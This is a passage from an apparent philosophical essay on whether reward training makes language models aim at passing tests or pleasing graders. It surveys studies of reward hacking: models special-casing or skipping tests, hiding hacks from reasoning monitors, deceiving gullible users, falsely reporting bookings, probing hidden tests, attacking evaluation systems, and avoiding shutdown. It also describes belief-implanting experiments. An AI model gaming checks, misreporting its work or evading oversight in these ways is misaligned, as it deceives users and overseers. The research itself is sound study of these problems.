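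The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network that learned only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found patterns of activity in it that encode whether each square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. When they altered the pattern for one square, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these patterns have the function of carrying information about the board, since they developed by making the predictions more accurate. They also give a general reason to expect such states. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a network of limited size can predict descriptions more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. But ordinary text lacks the fixed rules of a board game, and they expect the argument to hold only in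 limited domains.

Williams accepts that a pretrained model could use states about the world as a step towards predicting text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for instance, a model might start from the real capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it might rely entirely on which words tend to occur together. To find out which it does, Williams proposes adjusting the model's internal activity to match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. The real relations and the word statistics probably differ for countries such as Australia, whose name may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

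Chen, Gan and colleagues did something close to half of this experiment in 2023. They pushed two models' internal activity away from the pattern that corresponded to a city's true coordinates, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that they did not make the same comparison for word statistics. Chen, Gan and colleagues also scored answers against the facts. Both models had only been pretrained, so on Williams's account they should be judged by how probable their answers were as text.

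So a model may not need reward to have states about the world. Reward makes a clearer difference to what the outputs are for. Othello-GPT can have states about the board while its task is still to match a written record, so losing the game doesn't count as failure. If engineers then rewarded the same network for winning, it might keep its states about the board and use them to choose better moves. On this view, reward contributes more to directive content than to descriptive content, although most of the literature has looked for its effect on descriptive content.

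### Borrowed connections to the world

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that language models are a source of mental content. He finds it odd that fine-tuning, which he regards as relatively marginal, should determine whether a model has content when it isn't what makes today's models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Some very simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive results without any. Their reply is fair, and Grindrod's view of fine-tuning as marginal is also dated, because developers now spend a much larger share of their effort on the later stages of training.

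Grindrod proposes that a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to a language people already use. When a model writes "Paris", the word refers to Paris even if the model isn't expressing a thought of its own. If this is the only kind of meaning a model has, its outputs can be true or false, but that is no reason to think that any state inside it directs what it does.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters, but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. A sceptic could object that the connection to the world in a model's training history belongs to the human raters, and the model only borrows it. The uranium example is a partial answer, because people borrow such connections too. But someone who has learned about uranium from books can do an experiment and find that the books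 were wrong, whereas a model trained only on approval can be corrected only if a rater notices the mistake. The objection is strongest when a reward model stands in for the raters. It is weaker when a program runs the model's code, because although people wrote the tests, nobody's opinion determines what the code returns.

### What a directive state would be

Even if training strengthened a state because the state led to passed tests, it may not direct the model to pass tests. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't represent pumping or anything else. A signal can also exist because of an effect well beyond what it specifies. Bees dance because dancing helped their colonies survive, but a dance directs other bees to a patch of flowers.

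On Millikan's account, a directive representation needs something that uses it, and different versions of it must correspond to different results. Many states in a coding model could meet this standard with modest contents. Suppose a state takes one value when the prompt asks for the lower of the two middle numbers and another when it asks for their average, and later layers write the code accordingly. If training strengthened this arrangement because the resulting code passed its tests, then one value directs the model to return the lower number and the other directs it to return the average. Passing the tests explains why the arrangement persisted, but neither value represents passing.

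Papineau's account of desire suggests that a state directed at passing tests would have to combine with the model's beliefs about the tests, leading to different code as those beliefs varied. If the model believed that the tests required the lower middle value, the state would lead it to return that value. If the model could read the test file and believed that the tests were faulty, the state might lead it to special-case them. Training would also need to have strengthened the state because it led to passes in this flexible way. A habit of sorting the list first would not qualify, even if it had contributed to many passes.

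Coelho Mollo and Millière mostly leave directive content aside but come close to it when they discuss robots. Their blog post describes recent models that are trained on images, language and movement together, and in which some states persist because they help the system to "choose actions that make the world come out a certain way". The 2025 revision contrasts such systems with SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot but receives no further training on whether the robot succeeds. The language model's outputs in SayCan also have physical effects, but those effects never shaped its states.

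Like the trained robots, a model that learns from the results of its own commands on a computer has a history that connects its states to the results of behaviour. This is the kind of connection Dretske and Butlin look for in action. But a model with that history could have many small directive states, for running a draft, fixing an error or returning a certain value, and no single state directed at success.

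### Working code, passed tests or a high score

Even if a model has a more general directive state, its history may not determine what the state is directed at. The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* rules out some candidates. Sober describes a toy in which balls of different sizes fall through layers with progressively smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size. Comments that become more common only because they happen to appear in code that passes its tests are like the green colour. They didn't help the code pass, so whatever state produces them doesn't have the function of getting code through tests.

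But the distinction doesn't settle which link in a chain of causes determines the states' function. A median function that works on any list returns the right results for the twelve test lists, so the grader gives it a 1 and the update strengthens the states that produced it. Every link in this chain helped to bring about the update, unlike the colour of the balls. The frog's case has the same structure, since catching a fly provides a meal, which helps the frog survive and have offspring.

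One way to choose between two links in the chain is to ask what would have happened if one had occurred without the other. Working code that failed a faulty test would have received no reward, while code that passed the twelve tests but failed on every other list would have received full reward. By this reasoning, the states were selected for passing tests and not for writing working code. But code that failed the tests and received a 1 through a bug in the grader would have been just as successful in training, so the same reasoning implies that the states were selected for producing reward. Every state that reward has shaped would then be directed at reward. The frog's state would likewise be directed at having offspring, which few teleosemanticists want to say.

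A better approach is to ask how the model earned its reward. On Shea's account, contents are supposed to explain how a system succeeds at its task, and saying that it earned a high score doesn't explain how it did so. Suppose training rewarded a thousand programs for finding the median of a list. If all of them work on any list, that is a good explanation of how they passed the tests. If 600 of them special-case the tests, working code can account for at most 400 of the passes, and a state that contributed to all thousand is more plausibly directed at passing the tests. The answer then depends on how often the grader accepted code that didn't work, which developers could check if they kept training records. There would still be no sharp line, because the theory doesn't specify how many exceptions would change a state's function.

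Human feedback adds more links, because a rater has to believe that an answer is true before preferring it for its truth. In Williams's example of the Polish capital, if the raters haven't heard about the move to Kraków, they will prefer "Warsaw" and reject the correct answer, so feedback will stabilise the same falsehood as pretraining. Williams could reply that raters usually know the facts, and that the truth of an answer is then part of the reason they approve of it. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a long technical answer that raters can judge only by how convincing it sounds. When a reward model scores the answers, the approval it predicts is another candidate for what training selected.

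The variety of training tasks also affects what function a state acquires. If a state is active only when the model writes numerical code, the rewarded outputs it contributed to were all numerical code that worked or passed grading. If it contributes to mathematics, programming and web research, those outputs have little in common except that they did what the prompt asked and scored well. When graders are accurate, the outputs that score well are the ones that did what the prompt asked, so varied tasks alone don't make getting a high score a better candidate for the state's function than doing what the prompt asked. Grading mistakes do, because they reward outputs that scored well without doing what the prompt asked.

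Coelho Mollo and Millière consider traditional worries about determinate content misguided once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. They may be right when the aim is to explain what a model did in training, since "it wrote working code" and "it passed the tests" explain the same episodes as long as code passes the tests exactly when it works. But the difference matters for forecasting what the model will do with a faulty grader. They also suggest in their post that a model's contents may not match human concepts. In that case, "working code" and "passed tests" might both be rough translations of something people have no word for.

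*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) avoids much of this indeterminacy by defining functions without reference to history. It proposes that a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that each component's function is to make its particular contribution to that purpose. People needn't know what the components do. Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and it lasted because certain minerals formed plates that resist fractures. Forming those plates was the minerals' function, although no Roman could have conceived of them. The main argument for this view is that researchers who study the inside of a model usually want to explain how well it does what people now use it for, whatever it was trained to do.

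The two approaches disagree about a coding assistant that special-cases tests. People use it to get working code, so on the deployment view a state that leads to special-casing is malfunctioning. On a view based on history, the state may be doing what training selected it to do. The deployment view gives the answer a user would want, but it can't help determine what reward training adds, because a model without reward training would have the same function if people used it for the same purpose.

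### Functions that go unperformed

Even if a state's function were clear, the model might not do what the state has the function of making it do. Sperm cells have the function of fertilising eggs, but hardly any do. A prey animal does well to flee at the slightest sign of a predator, because a needless escape does little harm and missing a predator may be fatal. Even if only one in twenty of these alarms is right, the state that causes them still has the function of indicating predators. To acquire a function, a state must have performed it often enough in the past to explain why the state persisted, and that may be much less than half the time.

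Training could leave a language model in the same position. Suppose training strengthened a state because it led to code that passed the tests, and the tests always expected the average of the two middle values. The model later reads a note that the tests now expect the lower value, but it returns the average anyway. On a teleosemantic theory, the state may well have the function of getting code through the tests and have failed to perform it. But nothing in the model responded to the change, so the model had no effect-tracking disposition in this case. Further training could even stop the state from affecting the code, and the state would still keep its function at least for a while, though some versions of the selected-effects theory count only recent selection.

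A system can also have the disposition without the function. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a counterpart to the swamp replica, a network whose random starting weights happen to match a fully trained model's exactly. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but they hold that its states would have no functions and represent nothing, and that there would be no objective basis for calling its answers correct or incorrect. Even a little further training would start to change this. They also imagine a model that reaches the same weights through pretraining alone. It could have the contents that pretraining provides, but not those that the fully trained model gets from human feedback.

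All three models would special-case tests equally often and respond in the same way to a note about the grader. If a model has been rewarded for special-casing, that is a good reason to check for it. But the reward could have produced either a narrow habit or a general readiness to do whatever the model's grader rewards, and only the model's behaviour with unfamiliar graders would show which.

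## What models do when the grader and the task come apart

A model that does the work its designers wanted and a model that tries to get its grader's approval behave differently only when the grader makes mistakes, such as approving a wrong answer or passing code that doesn't work. Researchers have studied many such cases, and there are three rival explanations for the reward hacking they find.

A model may cheat by repeating a trick that earned reward during training, using it in similar situations whether or not it still earns reward. It may instead be imitating people, since public text contains many examples of programmers faking results to meet deadlines. Or it may adapt its cheating to what the current grader will accept.

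Three explanations of cheating predict different behaviour when a model that has learned to special-case visible tests for the median function gets a new grader that also searches the code for stored answers. If the model cheats out of habit, it would still store the answers. If it is imitating programmers, it would cheat about as often as the kind of programmer the prompt suggests, and would have done so to some extent before any reward training. If it is sensitive to its grader, it would stop storing answers and might look for another way to pass. An overall rate of cheating is compatible with all three explanations, so the most useful experiments vary the grader, the user or the instructions and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

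### Wrong answers that look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured what models learn from human raters' systematic mistakes. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The reward came from a reward model trained on either people's judgements of such arguments or their general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second, the model wrote a program and earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests in a set that averaged 34 tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by running a few simple tests of their own.

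Paid raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an argument and ten for a program, and they earned more for correct judgements. Correctness barely rose in any of the three runs, but the raters' approval rose.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
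|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

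In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness. The model got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The runs differed only in the reward, so the persuasiveness came from the reward's flaws. Imitation of persuasive human writing can't be the whole explanation, because the model rewarded for correctness was trained on the same writing.

On the programming task, the trained model used fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Raters found it harder to spot errors by reading the code and relied more on running tests. Some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote on the spot, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict what people test.

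A habit could also explain this behavior. Training had rewarded programs for handling simple inputs, and people test with simple inputs, so code that handles those and little else would pass even if the model predicted nothing about the rater. The model also had no information about the individual rater, so the experiment couldn't show whether its code would differ for a careful one.

### Telling users apart

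When the user also rates the replies, the conversation contains information about the grader. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in almost all of their scenarios. Each round of training made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely.

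In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them. Williams and colleagues then made the setup more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The prompts for the 2% hinted that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else good advice, even when two prompts were nearly identical and differed only in the user's character.

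Training can produce this because a model can earn slightly more reward by treating the two groups differently than by giving everyone sound advice. Suppose the gullible users, who make up 2% of the total, approve only of encouragement, and the others approve only of sound advice. A model that encourages everyone pleases 2% of users, and one that always gives sound advice pleases 98%. A model that tells the groups apart and responds to each accordingly pleases all of them.

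This result rules out a single fixed habit. Imitation doesn't explain it well either, since the original model had read the same kinds of text about gullible people without exploiting them. But the result is weaker evidence of sensitivity to the grader than it may seem, because a model can learn different responses to different cues, much as Dretske's bird learned to peck at red pellets. Williams and colleagues found that the model targeted gullible users even when it wasn't told in the prompt that they were gullible. Training could apparently use any cue that correlated with approval, whether or not the cue gave a reason to expect approval.

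One could separate the two readings by describing a gullible user in a way that never occurred in training. The model should recognise such a user if it works out who will approve, but not if it has learned two cued habits. Williams and colleagues didn't run exactly this test, but the harmful behaviour carried over to other topics within a scenario, and often to other scenarios, so any cued habits would have to be fairly broad.

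In another scenario, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to report a successful booking. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model trained on the filtered data didn't lie about bookings but talked users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Changing the grader changed the behavior that training produced, but Williams and colleagues trained a separate model under each condition, so the result doesn't show one model adapting to a new grader.

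Average scores can miss this kind of behaviour. When 2% of users were open to exploitation, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on safety tests. The models learned to behave well in situations that resembled the safety examples, but they still exploited the users who rewarded them for it.

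A similar problem appeared outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the sycophancy of OpenAI's chat models as a sign that reward hacking persists despite attempts to prevent it. The incident shows that the pressure exists in practice, but all three explanations are consistent with general flattery.

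The arithmetic models that Soubki and colleagues trained are a clearer case of habit, since they kept following hints in a test where every hint was wrong. In training, following hints had increased reward on average, and nothing in the prompt indicated which hints were wrong.

### Shortcuts in coding environments

Automatic tests can be wrong too, and a trick that works on one test suite may work on many others. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe a reasoning model that learned two such tricks while training on coding tasks. One made the program exit before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip the tests. The model came to use both on many tasks because they worked almost regardless of the task.

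A model that repeats the same trick on task after task could be acting out of habit, or it could have learned how the testing software works and be using the trick because it still succeeds. Its behavior would differ between the two cases only after someone fixed the flaw. A model acting out of habit should then keep trying the trick for a while, whereas one that has learned how the software works should switch to something else.

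Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding the model when its written reasoning showed no intention to cheat. A little of this training helped, but with more of it the model kept cheating and stopped revealing the intention in its reasoning.

Google found the same pattern by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept discussing its hacks about as often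 as before.

If the hacks also became 26% more common, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from 888 to about 801. The penalty would then have reduced open cheating only slightly and increased silent cheating about fourfold. The much larger drop in hacking words suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

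Training separated the model's cheating from its discussion of cheating, which was what the penalty caught. A rigid habit of doing both would have kept them together. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because hacks without the telltale words escaped the penalty and so became more common. Sensitivity to the grader would also require the model to discuss its hacks again when it had reason to believe that nobody was scoring its reasoning. The comparison run doesn't settle whether it would, because that run involved different training.

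### Cheating in current models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate solutions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

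The cheating made it hard to measure what the model could do. METR normally reports a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because several long tasks then had no data. METR must have flagged every attempt at those tasks as cheating, so the cheating was uneven across tasks. METR's figures don't show whether the tasks left without data were especially hard to solve honestly or especially easy to exploit.

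The code that revealed the hidden tests is better evidence of sensitivity than any of these numbers, because such code earns no reward by itself and helps only if the model then fits its answer to what it has learned. The model may have picked up the probing as a routine during training, but the routine still leads it to write different final code for different graders, so it is an effect-tracking disposition whatever produced it. METR didn't compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, so the evaluation can't establish how much of the disposition came from reward.

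In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests of hacking skill in which a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer environment, and rules limit what it may attack. Every model AISI examined tried to break the rules at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer, and some tried more than one of these in a single attempt.

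In one case, AISI set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Its persistence with changing methods suggests a disposition directed at the result, since a model following a single habit would have stopped when its usual method failed. But the model could also have been imitating a person stuck in a hacking contest, who might try one method after another, because a prompt to hack encourages that kind of writing.

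AISI found no clear relation between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. Comparisons between developers' models support this. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

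OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The two Google models presumably shared much of their pretraining text, yet their rates differ almost eightfold. Examples of human cheating in that text are therefore unlikely to explain the rates by themselves, though later training may determine how readily a model imitates those examples.

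Gray Swan favours habit as the explanation for the cheating. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the company says that models often learn reward hacking in training, when passing a check earns reward even if the model hasn't done the work. This is plausible, but average cheating rates can't confirm it. A model could score 50% by cheating half the time in every scenario, or by always cheating in half of them and never in the rest. Its behaviour would clearly depend on the situation only in the second case, and researchers would still have to find out which feature of the situation mattered.

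Instructions are one such feature. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's CheatBench test, says an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. On CheatBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, 11%, while xAI's Grok had a rate of 78%. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's scenarios, so a model's rate also depends partly on the test.

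Such an instruction doesn't change which outputs the tests accept, so a model that aimed only at passing them would ignore it, unless it suggested that someone was checking for cheating. A model that imitates a conscientious or a careless worker depending on the prompt would adjust readily. So would a model that follows instructions and had thought the shortcut was allowed. AISI's interviews with models are consistent with this last possibility, because models often described their forbidden actions as permitted, and AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect real misunderstanding.

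### What spreads once a model learns to cheat

A model's behaviour on other tasks is further evidence of why it cheats. If cheating is a narrow habit, it should stay close to the tasks where it was rewarded. If the model is imitating a dishonest character, it should also be dishonest in other ways. If it has become sensitive to graders, that sensitivity should extend to graders it has never encountered.

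In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, using either invented documents or the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt to sabotage code, although the training did not reward any of this. Højmark and colleagues cite the study as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misbehaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

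MacDiarmid's study varied how the training prompts presented cheating. When the prompts described it as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but showed little of the wider misbehaviour. This technique, called inoculation prompting, doesn't always work so well. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects on other behaviour.

The model earned reward by cheating under both kinds of prompt, so reward alone doesn't explain why its other behaviour differed. The persona reading of reward training explains this more easily, because breaking the rules suggests a dishonest author and taking a permitted shortcut doesn't. Imitation in this sense works alongside reward, which determines which actions become more common, while what the model learned from human text influences which other behaviour comes with them.

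*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, studied reward hacking without reinforcement learning. The researchers put together over a thousand short examples. In each one, a user asks for something simple, such as a poem or a small function, and explains how the answer will be scored, and the reply exploits the scoring method instead of doing the task well. The researchers then trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to imitate these replies by ordinary next-token prediction.

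The trained models cheated on new kinds of task. When they could choose their grader, they tended to pick less knowledgeable ones, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high reward. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as trying to avoid being shut down, even though the training examples were harmless.

No reward in this experiment depended on what the models' outputs achieved, so a model can acquire grader-directed behaviour without being rewarded for it. The models also did more than repeat an example when they chose an ignorant grader. They seem to have learned the pattern the examples shared, which was to look at how the score is assigned and then get it with as little effort as possible. Imitation can therefore produce sensitivity to graders, meaning a disposition that responds to how outputs are scored. Reward could also produce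 a habit of checking what the grader will score highly, so evidence that a model is sensitive to its grader doesn't show which kind of training made it so.

However, GPT-4.1 had already been trained on human feedback before Taylor and colleagues obtained it. A thousand examples may have been enough because earlier rewards had prepared the model to learn from them. Repeating the experiment with a purely pretrained model would help to settle this.

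*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* also treats the details of training as secondary. It revisits AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments where an agent's reward can differ from what the designers want. It reports that reinforcement learning does not correct the agents' failures, and attributes them to the combination of a capable model and a flawed objective. If this is right, a capable model may exploit a flawed score as soon as someone asks it to maximise that score. But current models differ widely on the same tests, which suggests that training still strongly affects how often they exploit a flawed score without being asked.

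Training a model to cheat can also make it more sensitive to graders in general. Højmark and colleagues examined versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. When they changed what these models believed a grader preferred, the models' behaviour shifted towards that preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A model that had learned only particular tricks would not respond so strongly to a new belief about the grader. The unmodified model's 33-point shift shows that a good deal of this sensitivity existed before any training specifically to cheat.

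## What happens when a model's beliefs about its grader are changed

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, kept the task the same and changed what the model believed about its grader, much as psychologists make a food unappealing to see whether an animal still works for it. Their experiment is the most direct test so far of whether reward training makes behaviour depend on expected effects. Experiments on cheating usually start with a flawed grader, and researchers have to work out afterwards why the model exploited the flaw.

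### Two models that write the same code

Suppose one coding model tries to write the code its developers want, and another tries to write the code its grader rewards. They earn the same reward on any task where the grader rewards what the developers want, so training on more such tasks won't separate them. The models would behave differently only if they came to believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers wanted.

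Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking insofar as it has some representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. "Grader" includes a reward model in training, the scorer of a test and a monitor that watches a model in use. Earning high reward does not by itself make a model reward-seeking. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race. As Turner argued, a system can do such things without representing reward at all.

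Some researchers measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They treat the result as a property of the model on a particular kind of task, because a model might think about graders when it codes but not when it chats.

### Teaching beliefs through documents

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt, but the model might not accept it. The beliefs in this experiment are false and rather silly, for instance that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain kind of loop. A capable model might also recognise the prompt as a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want. GPT-5.5's reasoning once raised the possibility that a stated grader preference was a trap.

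Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document finetuning. They wrote a description of a fictional world in which the belief was true. A language model split the description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 invented memos, news articles, blog posts and academic papers. They then trained the model under study on these documents with ordinary next-token prediction. When the model later writes code, the prompt doesn't mention the grader's preference, so the belief can influence the code only if the model has stored it and uses it unprompted.

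In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and Dumas (2025) tested how deeply models hold implanted beliefs by checking whether a model applied a belief in related reasoning, kept it when challenged, and represented it internally as it represents real knowledge. Prompting and direct edits to the network did poorly on these tests. Training on synthetic documents often did well, but beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle.

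Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had already used such documents to teach a model about graders. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe that experiment and repeat it with Llama 3.3 70B. The documents described 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to replies that recommend films. Further training then favoured replies that exploited most of these biases. Sheshadri and colleagues kept five biases out of this further training, so the model was never rewarded for exploiting them. It began to exploit them anyway, guided by beliefs about graders that it had learned only from the documents.

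The later training in the replication compared pairs of replies and favoured the one that exploited more biases. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model only to imitate high-scoring replies, the behaviour did not carry over to the five held-out biases. This suggests that learning from comparisons has an advantage over imitation, at least with this recipe. Both experiments set out to build a model that exploits its grader, whereas Højmark and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning produces this disposition when nobody intends it.

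Their documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show how a model responds, so they contain no examples of models adopting the grader's style for a model to imitate. This precaution may not remove every unwanted influence. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents discussing a model's tendency to hack rewards, without demonstrating it, can either increase or decrease the model's reward hacking (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*).

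### Why one changed belief was not enough

In early trials, Højmark and colleagues took models they had trained to please a known authority and used documents to change the models' beliefs about one authority at a time. Behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, had learned from the documents that an invented EU law required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. It concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions.

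They call this belief transfer. It could affect even a perfectly faithful model, because someone who learns that a grader rewards comprehensions might reasonably infer that users like them.

The solution was to teach each copy of the model two opposed preferences. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and that users prefer explicit loops, and a second copy learned the reverse. Both copies read equal amounts about each party, so a general increase in attention to graders or to comprehensions would affect them alike. The experiment also used preferences about single or double quotation marks and about whether code should catch errors or stop when one occurs. Besides the grader and users, the authorities were OpenAI's leadership and the invented EU law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model.

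Let R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) be the share of programs with feature f when the model believes that the grader G prefers f and another authority D prefers the alternative. The measure is

gap = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Using odds avoids understating changes in a feature that is already very common or very rare. A rise from 50% to 73% and one from 88% to 95% both give a gap of about 1. The researchers also smooth the rates slightly, because a rate of exactly 0 or 100% would make the gap infinite.

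A simple model shows what the gap captures. Suppose that a belief that the grader prefers f adds g to the log-odds of f, a belief that it prefers the alternative subtracts g, and the other authority's preference works the same way with strength d. If the model's ordinary habit gives log-odds of b, the two copies have log-odds of b + g − d and b − g + d. The gap is then

2 · (g − d)

Comparing two copies cancels out the habit b, which is a major advantage. But the gap measures only how much more weight the model gives the grader than its rival, so it is zero whether the model gives both no weight or equally large weight.

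### Models with a known favourite

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three versions of gpt-oss-120b, meant to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. For each version, they put the model in workspaces where the three authorities' wishes conflicted and told it which one to please. They kept the attempts in which it followed that instruction and rewrote its reasoning to present pleasing that authority as its own aim. Then they trained a fresh copy of the model to predict these edited attempts.

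On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whose preferences each of the three models favoured. The grader-pleasing model wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when the preferences were reversed. On three further sets of coding tasks, the method again identified this correctly for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but the user-pleasing model followed the grader's preferences slightly more than users'.

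Højmark and colleagues attribute this result to the original gpt-oss-120b, which already leaned towards the grader and which OpenAI had trained to rank company policy above users' requests. The user-pleasing version therefore had more to unlearn. It also learned its preference least firmly of the three versions, although all had the same amount of training. When asked directly whom it optimised for, it named users 82% of the time, whereas the grader-pleasing version named the grader 99% of the time. Its gap still moved towards users on all four sets of tasks, relative to the original model's.

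This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the method misread a user-pleasing model or correctly detected that the model still favoured its grader. A positive gap in an unfamiliar model is therefore weak evidence about whom that model favours overall, and a change in the gap between two versions of the same model is more informative.

A large gap alone doesn't show that reward training produced it, because Højmark and colleagues made all three versions in the validation by supervised finetuning, with no further reinforcement learning. The grader-pleasing version was trained on examples of other kinds of conflict, but it also applied its preference to coding styles and acted on beliefs it acquired later. Like the copy that imitates another model's successes, it got its disposition from predicting text. Earlier training may have helped, though, since the original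 gpt-oss-120b was not a purely pretrained model.

### Four checkpoints of o3

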